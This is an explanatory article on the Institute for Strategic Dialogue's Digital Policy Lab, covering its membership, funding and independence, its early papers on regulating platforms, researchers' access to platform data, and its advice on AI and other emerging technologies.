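# The Digital Policy Lab of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue

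## What is the Digital Policy Lab, who takes part and who pays for it?

The Digital Policy Lab (DPL) is a forum where officials from the European Commission and from ministries and regulators in fourteen countries discuss how governments should deal with harmful content and conduct online. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London-based charity, started it in 2020 and still runs it. ISD organises the meetings, brings in outside experts, and writes policy papers and shorter digests of new laws, which it publishes on its website.

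ISD's home page for the programme, *Digital Policy Lab*, calls the forum "an intergovernmental working group". "Intergovernmental" refers to the members, who work for governments and were invited by ISD, a charity. Unlike bodies such as the United Nations, the DPL is not based on a treaty, and nothing its members agree there can bind a government or a company.

Sasha Havlicek, still its chief executive, founded ISD in 2006 with the publisher George Weidenfeld. The charity studies extremism, hate and disinformation, and advises governments on them. ISD's *Governance* lists the UK charity and sister bodies in the United States, Germany, France, Jordan and Canada. The UK charity alone had an income of £6.13 million and 42 employees in 2024, according to Open Charities' *Institute For Strategic Dialogue*, a profile with figures from the charity register.

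*Online harms* means damage done through online services, whether by illegal material, such as terrorist propaganda, or by lawful content that hurts people. People disagree about how much lawful content the term should cover. ISD's *Digital Policy Lab: Policy Digest #1* (2021) gives disinformation, hate speech, and illegal, extremist or terrorist content as examples. In *Online Harms and Men and Boys' Health* (2026), ISD and Movember, a men's health organisation, counted 22 interconnected harms for men and boys alone. A government that adopts the wider usage also has to make more decisions about lawful speech.

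*Platform regulation* means laws and codes that put duties on companies hosting other people's content. Some duties concern the content itself, such as removing a given kind of post. Others concern the company's systems and require it to work out how its service could cause harm and then reduce that risk. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, and the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act of 2023 both rely on this risk-based method.

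A *recommender system* is software that predicts what a user will engage with and chooses or ranks what the user sees. Regulators care about these systems because they affect how many people see a post. ISD's *Policy Digest #2* (2022) reports that in January 2022 the European Parliament voted to require very large platforms to offer at least one recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Such a rule changes who sees posts without removing any.

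### From counter-extremism to platform rules

The DPL grew out of the Policy Planners Network on Countering Radicalisation and Extremism, an older network with a narrower subject, which ISD ran from 2008 to 2019. Its 12 governmental members shared information and guidance on counter-terrorism, extremism and hate, both online and offline. ISD's *European Counter-Radicalisation and De-radicalisation*, by Riazat Butt and Henry Tuck, compared the approaches of the Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark and Germany, which all belonged to the network. All but Denmark are now DPL members.

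The first DPL sessions ran from September 2020 to January 2021. *Digital Policy Lab '20* (Comerford, King and colleagues, 2021) collects the papers that ISD wrote for those sessions, most of them about how to regulate platforms. It says the new forum's purpose was to prevent and counter disinformation, hate speech, extremism and terrorism online, which was still close to the old network's purpose. ISD now describes the aim more loosely as "creating a safer digital environment", and the range of topics has widened too. Early sessions dealt with assessing online risks, researchers' access to platform data and emerging technologies. Later topics include safety-by-design (building protections into a product from the start), algorithmic systems and gender-based violence.

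### The members

ISD lists fourteen member countries. Ten are European: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Italy, Slovakia and Sweden. The other four are Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea. The European Commission also takes part. ISD does not list the agencies, so readers have to identify them from accounts of particular events.

The fullest of these is ISD's (2023) report on the September 2023 summit, which lists Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Germany's Federal Network Agency, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the UK communications regulator, Ofcom. The European Commission sent Prabhat Agrawal, a head of unit in its digital policy directorate, DG CNECT. Germany's economics ministry provided a panellist in 2024. The UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) and Public Safety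 Canada, the Canadian ministry for national security and policing, have each worked with ISD on a DPL working group.

That accounts for four of the fourteen countries. For the other ten, neither ISD's programme page nor its summit report identifies a ministry or regulator, so an outsider cannot tell, for example, whether Italy sends a media regulator, a diplomat or an interior ministry official. The balance between ministries and regulators affects what kind of forum the Lab is, because ministry officials draft laws and answer to ministers, while regulators apply the laws, often with statutory independence from those ministers.

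The United States is not on the list, but two of the eight entries in Policy Digest #2, which ISD introduced as an overview of developments in "DPL member countries", cover bills in the US Congress. A White House official, Cailin Crockett, attended the 2023 summit, as did Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, the Tech Ambassador of Denmark, which is not a listed member either. The United States may once have taken part more regularly, or ISD may have judged that members needed to follow the country where most of the largest platforms have their headquarters.

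### Sessions, digests and working groups

The DPL's routine work happens online. Before each session, ISD sends members a Policy Digest that summarises recent policy developments and sets out the session's topic, which officials then discuss by video. Members can tell ISD about anything it has missed, and ISD circulates a revised digest afterwards. ISD published Digest #1 on 23 November 2021, and ISD's *Policy Digest #22* (2025) is dated 8 September 2025, an average of about one every two months. Since a digest accompanies each session, the sessions have presumably been about as frequent.

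A digest has two parts. Section 1 contains short entries on individual laws, bills and codes. Each entry lists the measure's type (such as regulatory or self-regulatory), its legislative status and a few bullet points on its contents. Digest #2 has a typical entry on Ireland's Online Safety and Media Regulation Bill, which would create a Media Commission with an Online Safety Commissioner and allow fines of up to €20 million or 10% of annual turnover. ISD sometimes noted when a proposal was contentious. For example, it reported that more than 240 groups supported the American EARN IT Act, which would strip platforms of a legal defence in cases about child sexual abuse material, and that more than 60 human rights organisations opposed it as a threat to encryption.

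Section 2 compares how several governments handle the topic of the coming session. In Digest #1 that topic was election integrity, and ISD set out rules on illegal content, online advertising and foreign interference alongside the platforms' own policies. In Digest #2 it was risk assessment, and here the comparison is more useful than a list of laws would have been, because it shows how little the proposals had in common beneath the shared word "risk":

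- The EU's draft applied to platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and asked them to assess "systemic risks", including effects on fundamental rights and elections.
- Ireland's bill named categories of harmful content, such as cyberbullying and the promotion of self-harm, and added a test for other content that posed a foreseeable risk to someone's life or health.
- The UK's draft included content with a significant adverse effect on "an adult of ordinary sensibilities".
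- New Zealand's code was voluntary. Companies that signed it could choose the commitments that suited their own risk profile.

In its comparison, ISD warned that governments still had to think through definitions and methods to protect fundamental rights and make it less likely that authoritarian regimes would abuse similar approaches.

In a footnote to Digest #2, ISD invited members to send in their own submissions if they wished to "be featured in the digest", and it repeated the invitation in Digest #22. This is a sensible way to catch errors and omissions across fifteen jurisdictions, but it also lets a government contribute to the published description of its own policy. Digest #2 does not show which entries, if any, came from such submissions.

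The DPL covers some subjects at greater length in working groups, each a short series of online meetings between DPL members and experts from universities and civil society. Each group leads to a policy brief, which then feeds into the annual summit. ISD's two most recent examples are a 2025 group on online misogyny, held with the FCDO, and a 2026 group on youth radicalisation, held with Public Safety Canada. At the 2023 summit, ISD launched two papers and based discussions on earlier ones about ranking algorithms, crisis protocols and researchers' access to social media data.

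### The summits

ISD described the September 2023 event as its first in-person DPL summit since the pandemic, and on its programme page it dates the start of the series to this event. The British Embassy in Berlin hosted an evening reception. Participants discussed how to implement and enforce the DSA, the UK's Online Safety Bill, which was not yet law, and Australia's Online Safety Act. They also discussed legal protection for researchers, risks from algorithmic systems, and what to do about smaller platforms.

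The Canadian Embassy in Berlin hosted the October 2024 summit. The think tank interface, whose researcher Lisa Soder spoke at the summit, described one session in *Emerging AI Risks* (2024). It was a panel on 9 October about aligning platform regulation with AI regulation, with Amélie Heldt of the German economics ministry and Joanna Bryson, a professor who works on AI ethics and governance. The French Embassy in Berlin hosted the next summit on 2 and 3 July 2025. ISD's programme page gives the general theme for that year, keeping regulatory frameworks "resilient amid geopolitical change", but no agenda or list of participants. At the start of December 2026, the page listed no summit for 2026.

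Every host ISD names is a member government's embassy, and the meetings are now regularly held in Berlin. Germany helps fund the Lab, which partly explains the location.

### Who pays

The German Federal Foreign Office paid for the DPL's creation, through a unit that Comerford and colleagues identify as Division 607. ISD lists the Alfred Landecker Foundation (a private German foundation), the FCDO and Public Safety Canada as later supporters. Three of the four named funders are therefore departments of member governments. The Alfred Landecker Foundation says it funds the DPL's third phase, after "two successful rounds". Neither ISD's programme page nor the foundation's gives an amount. The foundation also mentions experts from industry among the participants, while ISD mentions only civil society and academia.

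The Charity Commission's *Financial history* of ISD's UK charity shows £357,040 in government grants in 2023, about 6% of that year's income of £5.72 million. The government share of funding across all of ISD could differ, because these figures cover only the UK charity, and a German ministry may well pay the separate German company instead.

ISD's *Partnerships and Funders* lists institutions that have given an ISD body more than £1,000 since January 2024. They include the European Commission and public bodies from at least seven of the DPL's fourteen member countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom). Some of these donors enforce the rules that the DPL discusses. The Commission's DG CNECT supervises the largest platforms under the DSA, and Germany's Federal Network Agency enforces the same law nationally. Another donor, DSIT, is the UK ministry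 responsible for the Online Safety Act. The list also includes Google.org, Microsoft and Spotify, from the industry that those rules regulate.

### Independence and scrutiny

ISD has a written funding policy to guard against donor influence. Under it, ISD will not accept money from a funder that tries to influence its "objectives, policies or decisions", and it reserves the right to return funds. ISD also states that its contracts keep donors from affecting research findings, and argues that having many kinds of funder protects it from depending on any one of them. If a donation raises doubts, ISD's own board makes the final decision.

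These rules are reasonable, but they deal mainly with funders that give orders. It is harder to write a rule against subtler pressure. A charity that hopes for another grant from a foreign ministry has a reason to choose subjects the ministry cares about and to criticise the ministry's own laws less, even if nobody asks it to. Nothing in the public record shows ISD doing this on the DPL's behalf. But the 2025 and 2026 working groups were each a collaboration with a government department that also funds the programme, so funders are at least close to the choice of subject. Donations from technology companies might push in the opposite direction, but two possible conflicts of interest shouldn't be treated as cancelling out.

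ISD also takes part in the debates it hosts. Its page for policymakers lists the DPL as part of its "policy advisory support", alongside its written evidence to a UK parliamentary inquiry into social media algorithms and a submission to an Australian royal commission on antisemitism. Officials who attend DPL sessions surely know that ISD has its own positions on what their governments should do, but a reader who sees the phrase "intergovernmental working group" on the cover of a paper may not.

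According to the disclaimer in the 2021 papers, the opinions in them "do not necessarily reflect the views of the participants, their governments or funders". A recommendation in a DPL paper is ISD's recommendation. Some or all members may also support it, but readers cannot infer that from the paper.

ISD's programme page offers digests and briefs but no minutes or attendance lists. There is a good case for keeping the sessions private, because officials can then compare half-finished bills and admit that enforcement is going badly, which they would be unlikely to do in front of the companies concerned. But without those records, journalists, legislators and platforms cannot see which government objected to what, or which experts ISD invited and which it left out, on questions that directly affect what people may say online.

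Critics of ISD have tended to focus more on its research and donors than on the DPL. The conservative Capital Research Center in Washington runs InfluenceWatch, a website on advocacy groups, which has a sceptical profile of ISD. The profile says, for instance, that ISD "claimed" to find growing numbers of people from parents' rights and Christian nationalist groups in its count of "anti-drag" incidents, and it lists the Gates Foundation and the Omidyar Network among the funders. The underlying complaint is about where ISD draws the line between extremism and ordinary conservative politics. ISD's funding policy answers this only in general terms, by describing the organisation as non-partisan. The issue matters for the DPL even if ISD's counts are accurate, because officials who rely on its briefings also take in its definitions.

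### A network that regulators run themselves

Unlike the DPL, the Global Online Safety Regulators Network, which began in November 2022, is governed by its members. Only regulators with online safety functions in law can join, and they must meet tests of independence and commitment to human rights. Coimisiún na Meán's *Global Online Safety Regulators Network*, a page by the Irish media regulator that chairs the network in 2026, lists nine members, seven from DPL countries and the others from Fiji and South Africa. The network's *Terms of Reference* (2024) take effect only once all members agree to them, and members elect the chair. The network also takes positions in its members' name, which the DPL does not. In its *Position Statement* (2026) on supervising platforms, for example, a working group of regulators agreed on a guiding definition of supervision. ISD is one of the network's more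 than thirty observers. The DPL is open to a broader range of participants, since ministries can take part, including those of countries such as Canada that have no member regulator in the network. When Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, recommended that governments strengthen networks of regulators, it named the Regulators Network as a starting point and did not mention the DPL.

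### Evidence of influence

Outside evidence confirms that the DPL attracts the people it is meant for. The Global Online Safety Regulators Network's *GOSRN Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the DPL in Germany, along with RightsCon and the Internet Governance Forum, among the events at which the network was represented that year. Embassies have lent the DPL their buildings, and three governments have funded it.

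No evidence has turned up that any member then did something differently. ISD's programme page and the Alfred Landecker Foundation's account describe the DPL's aims and activities but name no law, regulatory guidance or ministry decision that changed because of it. The Regulators Network records only attendance. Government archives or a funder's internal evaluation could contain such a case, and officials may well use what they learn in a seminar without crediting it.

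Resemblance between a DPL paper and a later law would not show that the DPL influenced the law either. The Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020, during the DPL's first round of sessions, and ISD was by then writing papers about ideas that the Commission's lawyers had already put into a draft. Stronger evidence would be a consultation document that cites a DPL brief, or an official who explains on the record what a session changed.

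## What did its first papers say about regulating online platforms?

The papers from the DPL's first sessions mostly argue for regulating how platforms work rather than what their users post. *Digital Policy Lab '20 Companion Papers* (Colliver, Comerford and colleagues, 2021) covers five subjects in some 80 pages: transparency, existing models of regulation, the EU and UK proposals of December 2020, competing visions of the internet, and problems that lawmakers had yet to solve. Alex Krasodomski-Jones of the think tank Demos wrote the fourth paper, and ISD staff wrote the others. The transparency paper also includes points from the November 2020 session but does not attribute any of them to a government.

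### Why transparency came first

ISD put transparency ahead of other rules for a practical reason. Governments can't tell which measures would be effective and proportionate until they know how large a problem is and how platforms contribute to it, and in 2020 the companies held most of that information. ISD therefore called transparency "not an end in itself, but a prerequisite" for trust and oversight. It wanted platforms to open up four areas:

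- **Content and moderation:** what people post publicly, which researchers should be able to search with software, and how the company decides what to remove.
- **Complaints and redress:** what users report, what the company does about it, and how people can appeal.
- **Advertising:** who paid for an advert, and why a given user saw it.
- **Platform architecture and design:** how the service itself, including its recommender systems, affects what people see and do.

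In each area, ISD wanted to know a company's policies, its processes for applying them, and the outcomes. For disinformation, it asked what the company counts as illicit coordination, whether its investigators cover enough languages, and how many real users fake accounts reached. Most transparency reports at the time gave simple figures for removals, which are hard to interpret alone because removals can rise when there is more hate speech or when moderators get better at finding it.

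The paper's best-known figure comes from an internal Facebook report from 2016. According to Colliver and colleagues, the report found that 64% of people who joined an extremist group on the platform did so only because Facebook's algorithm recommended it. They took this from a Wall Street Journal article about leaked material and give no sample size, country or definition of "extremist". The word "only" also makes a stronger causal claim than such a figure can usually support. Facebook could presumably count how many people joined through a recommendation, but some of them might have found the group anyway. The figure is better evidence for ISD's narrower point that Facebook had studied the question years earlier and outsiders learned the result only through a leak.

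The lack of data also limited ISD's own research. With the BBC, it found that a set of websites spreading Covid-19 disinformation had received over 80 million engagements on Facebook, six times the combined total for the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Engagements, such as reactions and comments, don't show how many people saw something. The paper recounts that Facebook made this point to journalists who had used engagement data to argue that conservative commentators dominated the platform. Facebook was right that engagement and reach are different, but it didn't give outsiders the data on reach, so they couldn't check how much the difference mattered. They also couldn't verify YouTube's claim to have halved its recommendations of "borderline content and harmful misinformation".

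ISD accepted that opening platforms up could help people who run disinformation campaigns avoid detection, by revealing detection methods, and could threaten users' privacy, since data about posts is also data about the people who wrote them. It argued that the first risk need not rule out outside scrutiny, and that a good system would show how a platform works overall while protecting individuals' privacy. This is reasonable as a principle, but the paper gives little detail on how to do it. Facebook had already cut back outside access to its data after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users, and ISD complained that the cuts also obstructed legitimate research.

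### Rules for content and rules for systems

For the December 2020 session, ISD sorted new regulation into *content-based* rules, about removing particular kinds of post, and *systemic* rules, about how companies design and run their services.

ISD thought the voluntary schemes that preceded both had fallen short. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, kept a shared database of over 200,000 digital fingerprints of terrorist images and propaganda. But the gunman who attacked Halle, Germany, in October 2019 broadcast the shooting on Twitch, which was not yet a member.

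Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, known as NetzDG, was the main content-based example. It gave large social media companies 24 hours to act on user-reported posts that were "manifestly illegal", and generally seven days for other illegal posts, with fines of up to €50 million. The usual criticism of such laws is that they encourage "overblocking", since a company facing a short deadline and a large fine has good reason to delete any post it is unsure about. France's Constitutional Council struck down most of a similar French law in 2020 because it infringed freedom of speech.

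ISD preferred systemic rules to content-based ones, but its evidence against content-based rules was mixed. In the fifth paper, it wrote that they had largely proved ineffective against hate speech at scale. It did not reconcile this with the second paper, in which it reported that an independent review for the German justice ministry had found NetzDG broadly effective in reducing hate speech on platforms.

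The two-way split is also fairly coarse. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights used four categories in its survey of 26 laws in 19 jurisdictions, as described in Just Security's *Online Safety Regulations Around the World*: content rules, design rules, transparency mandates and procedural safeguards. Most of the laws combined several of them. The DSA does too, since it requires platforms to handle reports of illegal posts and to assess risks.

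### The EU and UK proposals

ISD's third paper summarised the draft DSA and the plans for the UK's Online Safety Bill for a session on 27 January 2021. The two were at different stages. The European Commission had published a complete legal text, while the UK government had published only its response to a consultation, with a bill to follow. These were the main differences:

| | EU draft | UK proposals |
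|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | Graded duties by type and size of service, with risk assessments for the largest platforms | A "duty of care" to protect users from significant physical or psychological harm |
| Lawful but harmful content | No definition and no duty to remove it | The largest, riskiest services must address it for adults; all services likely to attract children must protect them |
| Harm to society | Covered, including risks to elections and public health | Disinformation covered only if it could seriously harm individuals |
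| Private messaging | Outside the definition of an online platform | Included |
| Researchers | Vetted academics can get data from the largest platforms | Ofcom must write a report on the subject |
| Enforcement | Mainly the country where the company has its EU base, with the Commission able to step in | Ofcom |
| Maximum fine | 6% of annual turnover | £18 million or 10% of global turnover, whichever is higher |

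Both proposals kept the principle that a platform isn't automatically liable for what its users post. The EU draft still required a hosting company to act once it knew about illegal content, and still banned governments from requiring general monitoring of users.

The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, well within the three years ISD had allowed for negotiations, and the UK passed its Act a year later. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) describes a final EU law with the same basic structure as the draft. The largest services must assess systemic risks, reduce them, and pay for independent audits. These services include shopping and pornography sites as well as social media, and in August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT.

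The Commission has started to apply the law to product design, as ISD hoped systemic rules would allow. Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* covers a preliminary finding that design features of Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive use. In November 2026 the EU told TikTok to change its main feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* records that on 30 November Meta accepted binding commitments to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, and that it has four months to carry them out.

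The Commission published its draft four days after the DPL's second session ended, and the UK's duty of care dates from a government white paper of April 2019, so none of this should be credited to the DPL.

### Five models of the internet

Krasodomski-Jones's paper is a "provocation" about who should hold power online. He names four contenders: states, corporations, individuals and machines. By machines he means AI and "trustless" technology, such as encryption and blockchains, which people can use without having to trust a central authority. Drawing on an earlier paper by Kieron O'Hara and Wendy Hall, *Four Internets*, he then describes five ways to divide power among them:

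- In the **corporate internet**, the closest to what Western users have now, a few large companies set the rules and users have little say.
- In the **autocratic internet**, with China as the main example, the state is in charge and companies act as extensions of it.
- In the **libertarian internet**, companies and their customers make their own arrangements, with almost no regulation.
- In the **machine internet**, AI systems and code set and enforce the rules, eventually outside the control of any state or company.
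- In the **EU internet**, the state uses law to defend citizens' rights against companies.

He considers the EU model perhaps the closest governments have come to a liberal democratic internet, but criticises it as a series of reactions to harms. He argues that too much power for any of the four would undermine democracy, and urges democratic states to drop their "authoritarian vocabulary of take-downs, blocks, bans and censorship". His position contrasts with the removal deadlines surveyed elsewhere in the collection.

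Krasodomski-Jones calls his diagrams of the models caricatures. They help show who gains power from a proposal, but they don't settle hard cases. End-to-end encryption, for example, protects individuals from both states and companies, but also makes it harder for police to investigate crimes against other individuals. The paper acknowledges this conflict but doesn't propose a way to resolve it.

### What ISD expected, and what happened

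The fifth paper, *Future Considerations for Online Regulation*, is the most useful to read now because its claims can be checked against later events.

ISD worried about who would enforce the DSA. Many of the largest companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so under the draft an Irish regulator would often be responsible for dealing with harm experienced in other countries, without being accountable to their governments. The final law reduced this problem by giving the Commission direct power to enforce it against the largest platforms, but Ireland still has a large role. In October 2026, X lost an Irish High Court case in which it argued that the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, had exceeded its powers in handling user complaints (The Irish Times, *Elon Musk's 'X' loses High Court challenge handling of complaints*, 2026).

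ISD expected platforms' duties in crises such as pandemics and terrorist attacks to remain "light-touch". The draft DSA only encouraged voluntary protocols. Under the final DSA, as Peers notes, the largest platforms can be required to respond to a crisis. EU lawmakers added this power during negotiations in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

ISD also argued that the number of users is a poor measure of danger. Extremists may first meet people on a large platform, but they often recruit in smaller, less moderated spaces. ISD hoped that better data would eventually let regulators rely less on size. The DSA's strictest duties still apply only to services used by at least 10% of the EU's population.

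Finally, ISD saw a choice between improving companies' existing reports and creating new kinds of outside audit. The DSA does some of both, since companies assess their own risks and independent auditors then check their compliance. Platforms now publish these documents every year, giving outsiders much more information than they had in 2020. But *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) calls them "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and its publisher, Tech Policy Press, built an AI search tool to help people use them.

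Regulators have their own powers to demand information, and companies are challenging some of those demands. In *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes X calling Ofcom's request "the most burdensome" it has had from any regulator.

### Researcher data access since 2020

*Researcher data access* means rules or arrangements that let independent researchers study data held by platforms. It is a good test of the transparency paper because ISD strongly wanted it and the EU then legislated for it. ISD also stood to benefit, since it studies platforms professionally.

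In November 2020, researchers' access to platform data depended on what companies chose to offer. Colliver and colleagues cited Twitter's official interface for retrieving posts and CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool for tracking public content, as ways to make platforms easier to observe. They called Social Science One, which gave vetted academics large anonymised Facebook datasets, a positive step, but said it was narrow and had yet to deliver major results. TikTok had no official interface for researchers.

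The Commission's draft of December 2020 included a legal right for researchers to access data, in what was then Article 31. Researchers would need an academic affiliation, relevant expertise, independence from commercial interests and the means to keep data secure, and could use the data only to study systemic risks. Requiring an academic affiliation would have excluded most charities, probably including ISD.

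This right became Article 40 of the final law, which has two main routes to data. Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data, and researchers at non-profit organisations as well as universities can apply directly to the platform for it. Article 40(4) covers data that is not public, such as a company's internal tests of new features, and the procedure is much more demanding. The Commission adopted detailed rules for it in July 2025, and researchers have been able to apply since 29 October that year.

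Bruns (2026) explains the Article 40(4) process in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a set of notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Researchers prepare a separate application for each platform, with a data management plan, a data protection assessment and strict security arrangements. They must show that they can't get the data elsewhere. The regulator in their own country can help assess the application, but the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. For most platforms, that country is Ireland. Researchers also have to guess what data exists, because the catalogues that platforms must publish are still superficial. By 16 September 2026, nearly eleven months after applications opened, regulators had not approved any.

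The meaning of "data" is also disputed. Neither Article 40 nor the detailed rules define it, and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this gap by taking "data" to mean only aggregated and anonymised datasets that they have defined in advance. This would especially hinder researchers who need to read posts closely and not just count them.

The Commission has done more to enforce access to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA, partly for failing to give researchers this access. The other breaches concerned X's paid "blue checkmarks" and its advertising archive. X wants the courts to overturn the fine, and the US government has announced that it will join the case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply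 with the law, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. Meta's commitments of November 2026 deal with the findings about reporting and complaints, but not the one about researchers' access to data.

Meanwhile, platforms withdrew the voluntary tools that ISD had pointed to. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). New laws formally give researchers access to more data, as expected, but it is far from clear that a typical researcher can see more now than in 2020.

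The UK is further behind. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government set up a system for researchers who study online safety, but ministers still have to create one. A taskforce set up by Smart Data Research UK, a public research programme, found that researchers still face "significant barriers" (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Boutopoulou, the taskforce report's lead author, recommends that the UK develop three routes together: collecting public posts automatically, letting users donate their own data, and creating an independent body to provide data that only the platforms hold. She expects the independent body to take the longest, partly because the government would have to settle how to fund and govern it.

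### Lawful but harmful content

The most serious objection to the UK's original plan was about free expression. Critics asked why a regulator should press companies to suppress speech that Parliament had not made illegal. A company can't easily predict what will cause a stranger psychological harm, so if it faces a large fine it will tend to remove too much. Speakers would lose access to an audience without having broken any law or had a hearing in court.

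Just Security bases a version of this argument on international human rights law. The NYU centre recommends that governments require platforms to remove only explicitly illegal content, unless governments can define the harmful content precisely enough to meet the "legality" standard, which requires a restriction on speech to be clear enough for people to know what it forbids. "Significant adverse psychological impact", which was part of the UK's proposed test, seems unlikely to meet this standard.

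ISD warned that a broader definition of harm would increase the risk to free speech, and it asked how anyone would prove that a post had caused psychological damage. But it also saw a problem with leaving lawful content out of regulation. Platforms already remove a great deal of lawful speech under their terms of service, and without regulation they do so with no independent oversight. ISD suggested a partial solution of applying systemic rules only to illegal content, expecting the resulting improvements in transparency and design to reduce other harms as well. It offered no evidence on how large this side effect would be.

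The UK government dropped the duty concerning adults from its bill in November 2022, after objections from free speech campaigners and some of its own MPs. The Act that Parliament passed in 2023 requires services to deal with illegal content. The largest must also apply their own terms of service consistently and offer adults optional tools for seeing less of certain lawful material, such as posts that encourage self-harm or eating disorders.

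The Act still requires services to limit children's access to some lawful content. Because services have to work out who is a child, adults may also have to prove their age to see material that is legal for them. The DSA raises a milder form of the same objection. Platforms must reduce "negative effects on civic discourse", and a cautious company might do that by making some lawful political speech harder to find, even though the DSA does not order platforms to remove lawful posts.

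The UK's compromise deals with the strongest part of the free-expression objection, since Ofcom can't require a platform to remove lawful posts for adult users. It does much less about ISD's other concern, because Ofcom can make a large platform follow its own rules on lawful speech, but the company still writes those rules and can change them.

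## What has it told governments about AI and other new technologies?

The DPL's first papers were mostly about large companies that a regulator could identify, question and fine. By 2023 ISD was also writing about networks that no company controls, and about AI models that anyone can use to produce text and images. Most of its advice on these subjects is in two papers. The first grew out of meetings with officials. A single researcher wrote the second, largely from published sources.

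### Decentralised networks, language models and virtual worlds

In May and June 2023, ISD held two working group meetings on emerging technologies. *Emerging Platforms and Technologies* (Dorn, Bundtzen and colleagues, 2023) sets out the policy advice that followed. It lists Australia, Germany, New Zealand, Slovakia, the UK, the United States and the EU among the DPL members who took part, so the United States apparently belonged to the forum at that time. As with the 2021 papers, the views are not necessarily those of the governments.

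A *decentralised* social network runs on many separate servers, each with its own administrator. On PeerTube, free software for building video sites, a far-right group can set up a server that it alone controls, and anyone who wants to remove a video against the group's will has to take the whole server offline. Odysee, a video site built on blockchain technology, paid its users in cryptocurrency. ISD found that 53 German-language far-right and conspiracist accounts there had received about $122,000, an average of roughly $2,300 each.

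Dorn and colleagues warn that companies sometimes use the word "decentralised" as an excuse for not removing content. Odysee could hide channels and block videos by country, so it could also obey a removal order. For services that really are decentralised, they recommend that governments clarify which laws apply, require providers to appoint a legal representative in the country, and help volunteers with free moderation software. Requiring a representative doesn't guarantee a response, however. Germany already had this rule, but Telegram didn't respond to official notices until the government published them in its Federal Gazette and added pressure through the media and other countries.

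*Extended reality* covers virtual reality and technology that lays digital images over the physical world. Its concerns include harassment that feels physical, extremist recruitment, and realistic rehearsals for attacks. It recommends that governments define these harms, check whether their criminal law covers them, and develop standards for gathering evidence, since an encounter between two avatars may leave no record. Much of this was speculative, and Dorn and colleagues acknowledge that the fully connected "metaverse" did not exist. One of their few concrete cases, recreations of Nazi gas chambers, came from Roblox, a gaming platform that people mostly use on ordinary screens.

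*Large language models* (LLMs) are AI models trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. In one test the paper cites, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote text supporting 80 of the 100 false narratives researchers gave it. Its successor, GPT-4, did so even more often. Dorn and colleagues want new rules on access, accountability, liability, safety and detection. For example, developers would have to vet customers who build their own products on a model. But they note that a propagandist who fails the vetting could switch to an open model, which anyone can download and run.

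The paper accepted self-regulation as an "interim approach" until such rules arrived. Its main example was the voluntary commitments seven American companies had made to the White House in July 2023. These applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and its contemporaries, so they left out every system the public was then using. Dorn and colleagues thought those systems already posed severe risks. ISD had also concluded in 2021 that voluntary schemes against terrorist content fell short. Still, the alternative in 2023 was to wait for binding rules, and the EU's rules for such models didn't apply until August 2025.

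### The 2024 primer

ISD published the second paper, *Terrorism, Extremism, Disinformation and Artificial Intelligence* (Gandhi, 2024), in January 2024. It is an introduction for officials, based on desk research and informal interviews with colleagues at ISD and Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Gandhi states that it is "not the direct product" of any DPL working group, so it is weaker evidence than the 2023 paper of what members were discussing.

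Gandhi sorts AI systems into five groups by what they do:

- Some generate content, such as chatbots and the tools behind *deepfakes*, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors such material, had archived over 5,000 AI-generated items from terrorists and violent extremists by November 2023.
- Others target and spread it, through personalised political adverts or automated accounts. Gandhi uses Cambridge Analytica as his case study but adds that several studies found such targeting to have limited effects.
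- Recommender systems rank what people see. He treats the "filter bubble", in which a feed cuts people off from opposing views, as an unproven hypothesis.
- Detection systems look for hate speech, extremist material and deepfakes.
- The most capable general-purpose models may threaten public safety because of the range of things they can do.

The grouping is useful because the remedies differ. Privacy law, for instance, can restrict the data used to target adverts but does little about a forged video that everyone sees. The groups overlap, since a single LLM can write a false story, run the account that posts it and help a moderator find it.

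Gandhi reports that ISD and the research company CASM Technology can identify hate speech on Facebook, 4chan and Reddit with 70 to 90% accuracy. This is ISD's figure for its own system, and he doesn't separate missed hate speech from false alarms. If 200 of 10,000 posts were hateful and the system classified 90% of each kind correctly, it would flag 180 hateful posts and 980 harmless ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong. Researchers estimating trends can correct for this if they know the error rates, but a platform that deleted every flagged post would mostly be deleting lawful speech.

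### Three problems with general-purpose models

Gandhi treats the last group separately, using an analysis from a July 2023 paper by 24 experts from universities, civil society and industry. The paper is about *foundation models*, which developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. LLMs are the best-known kind.

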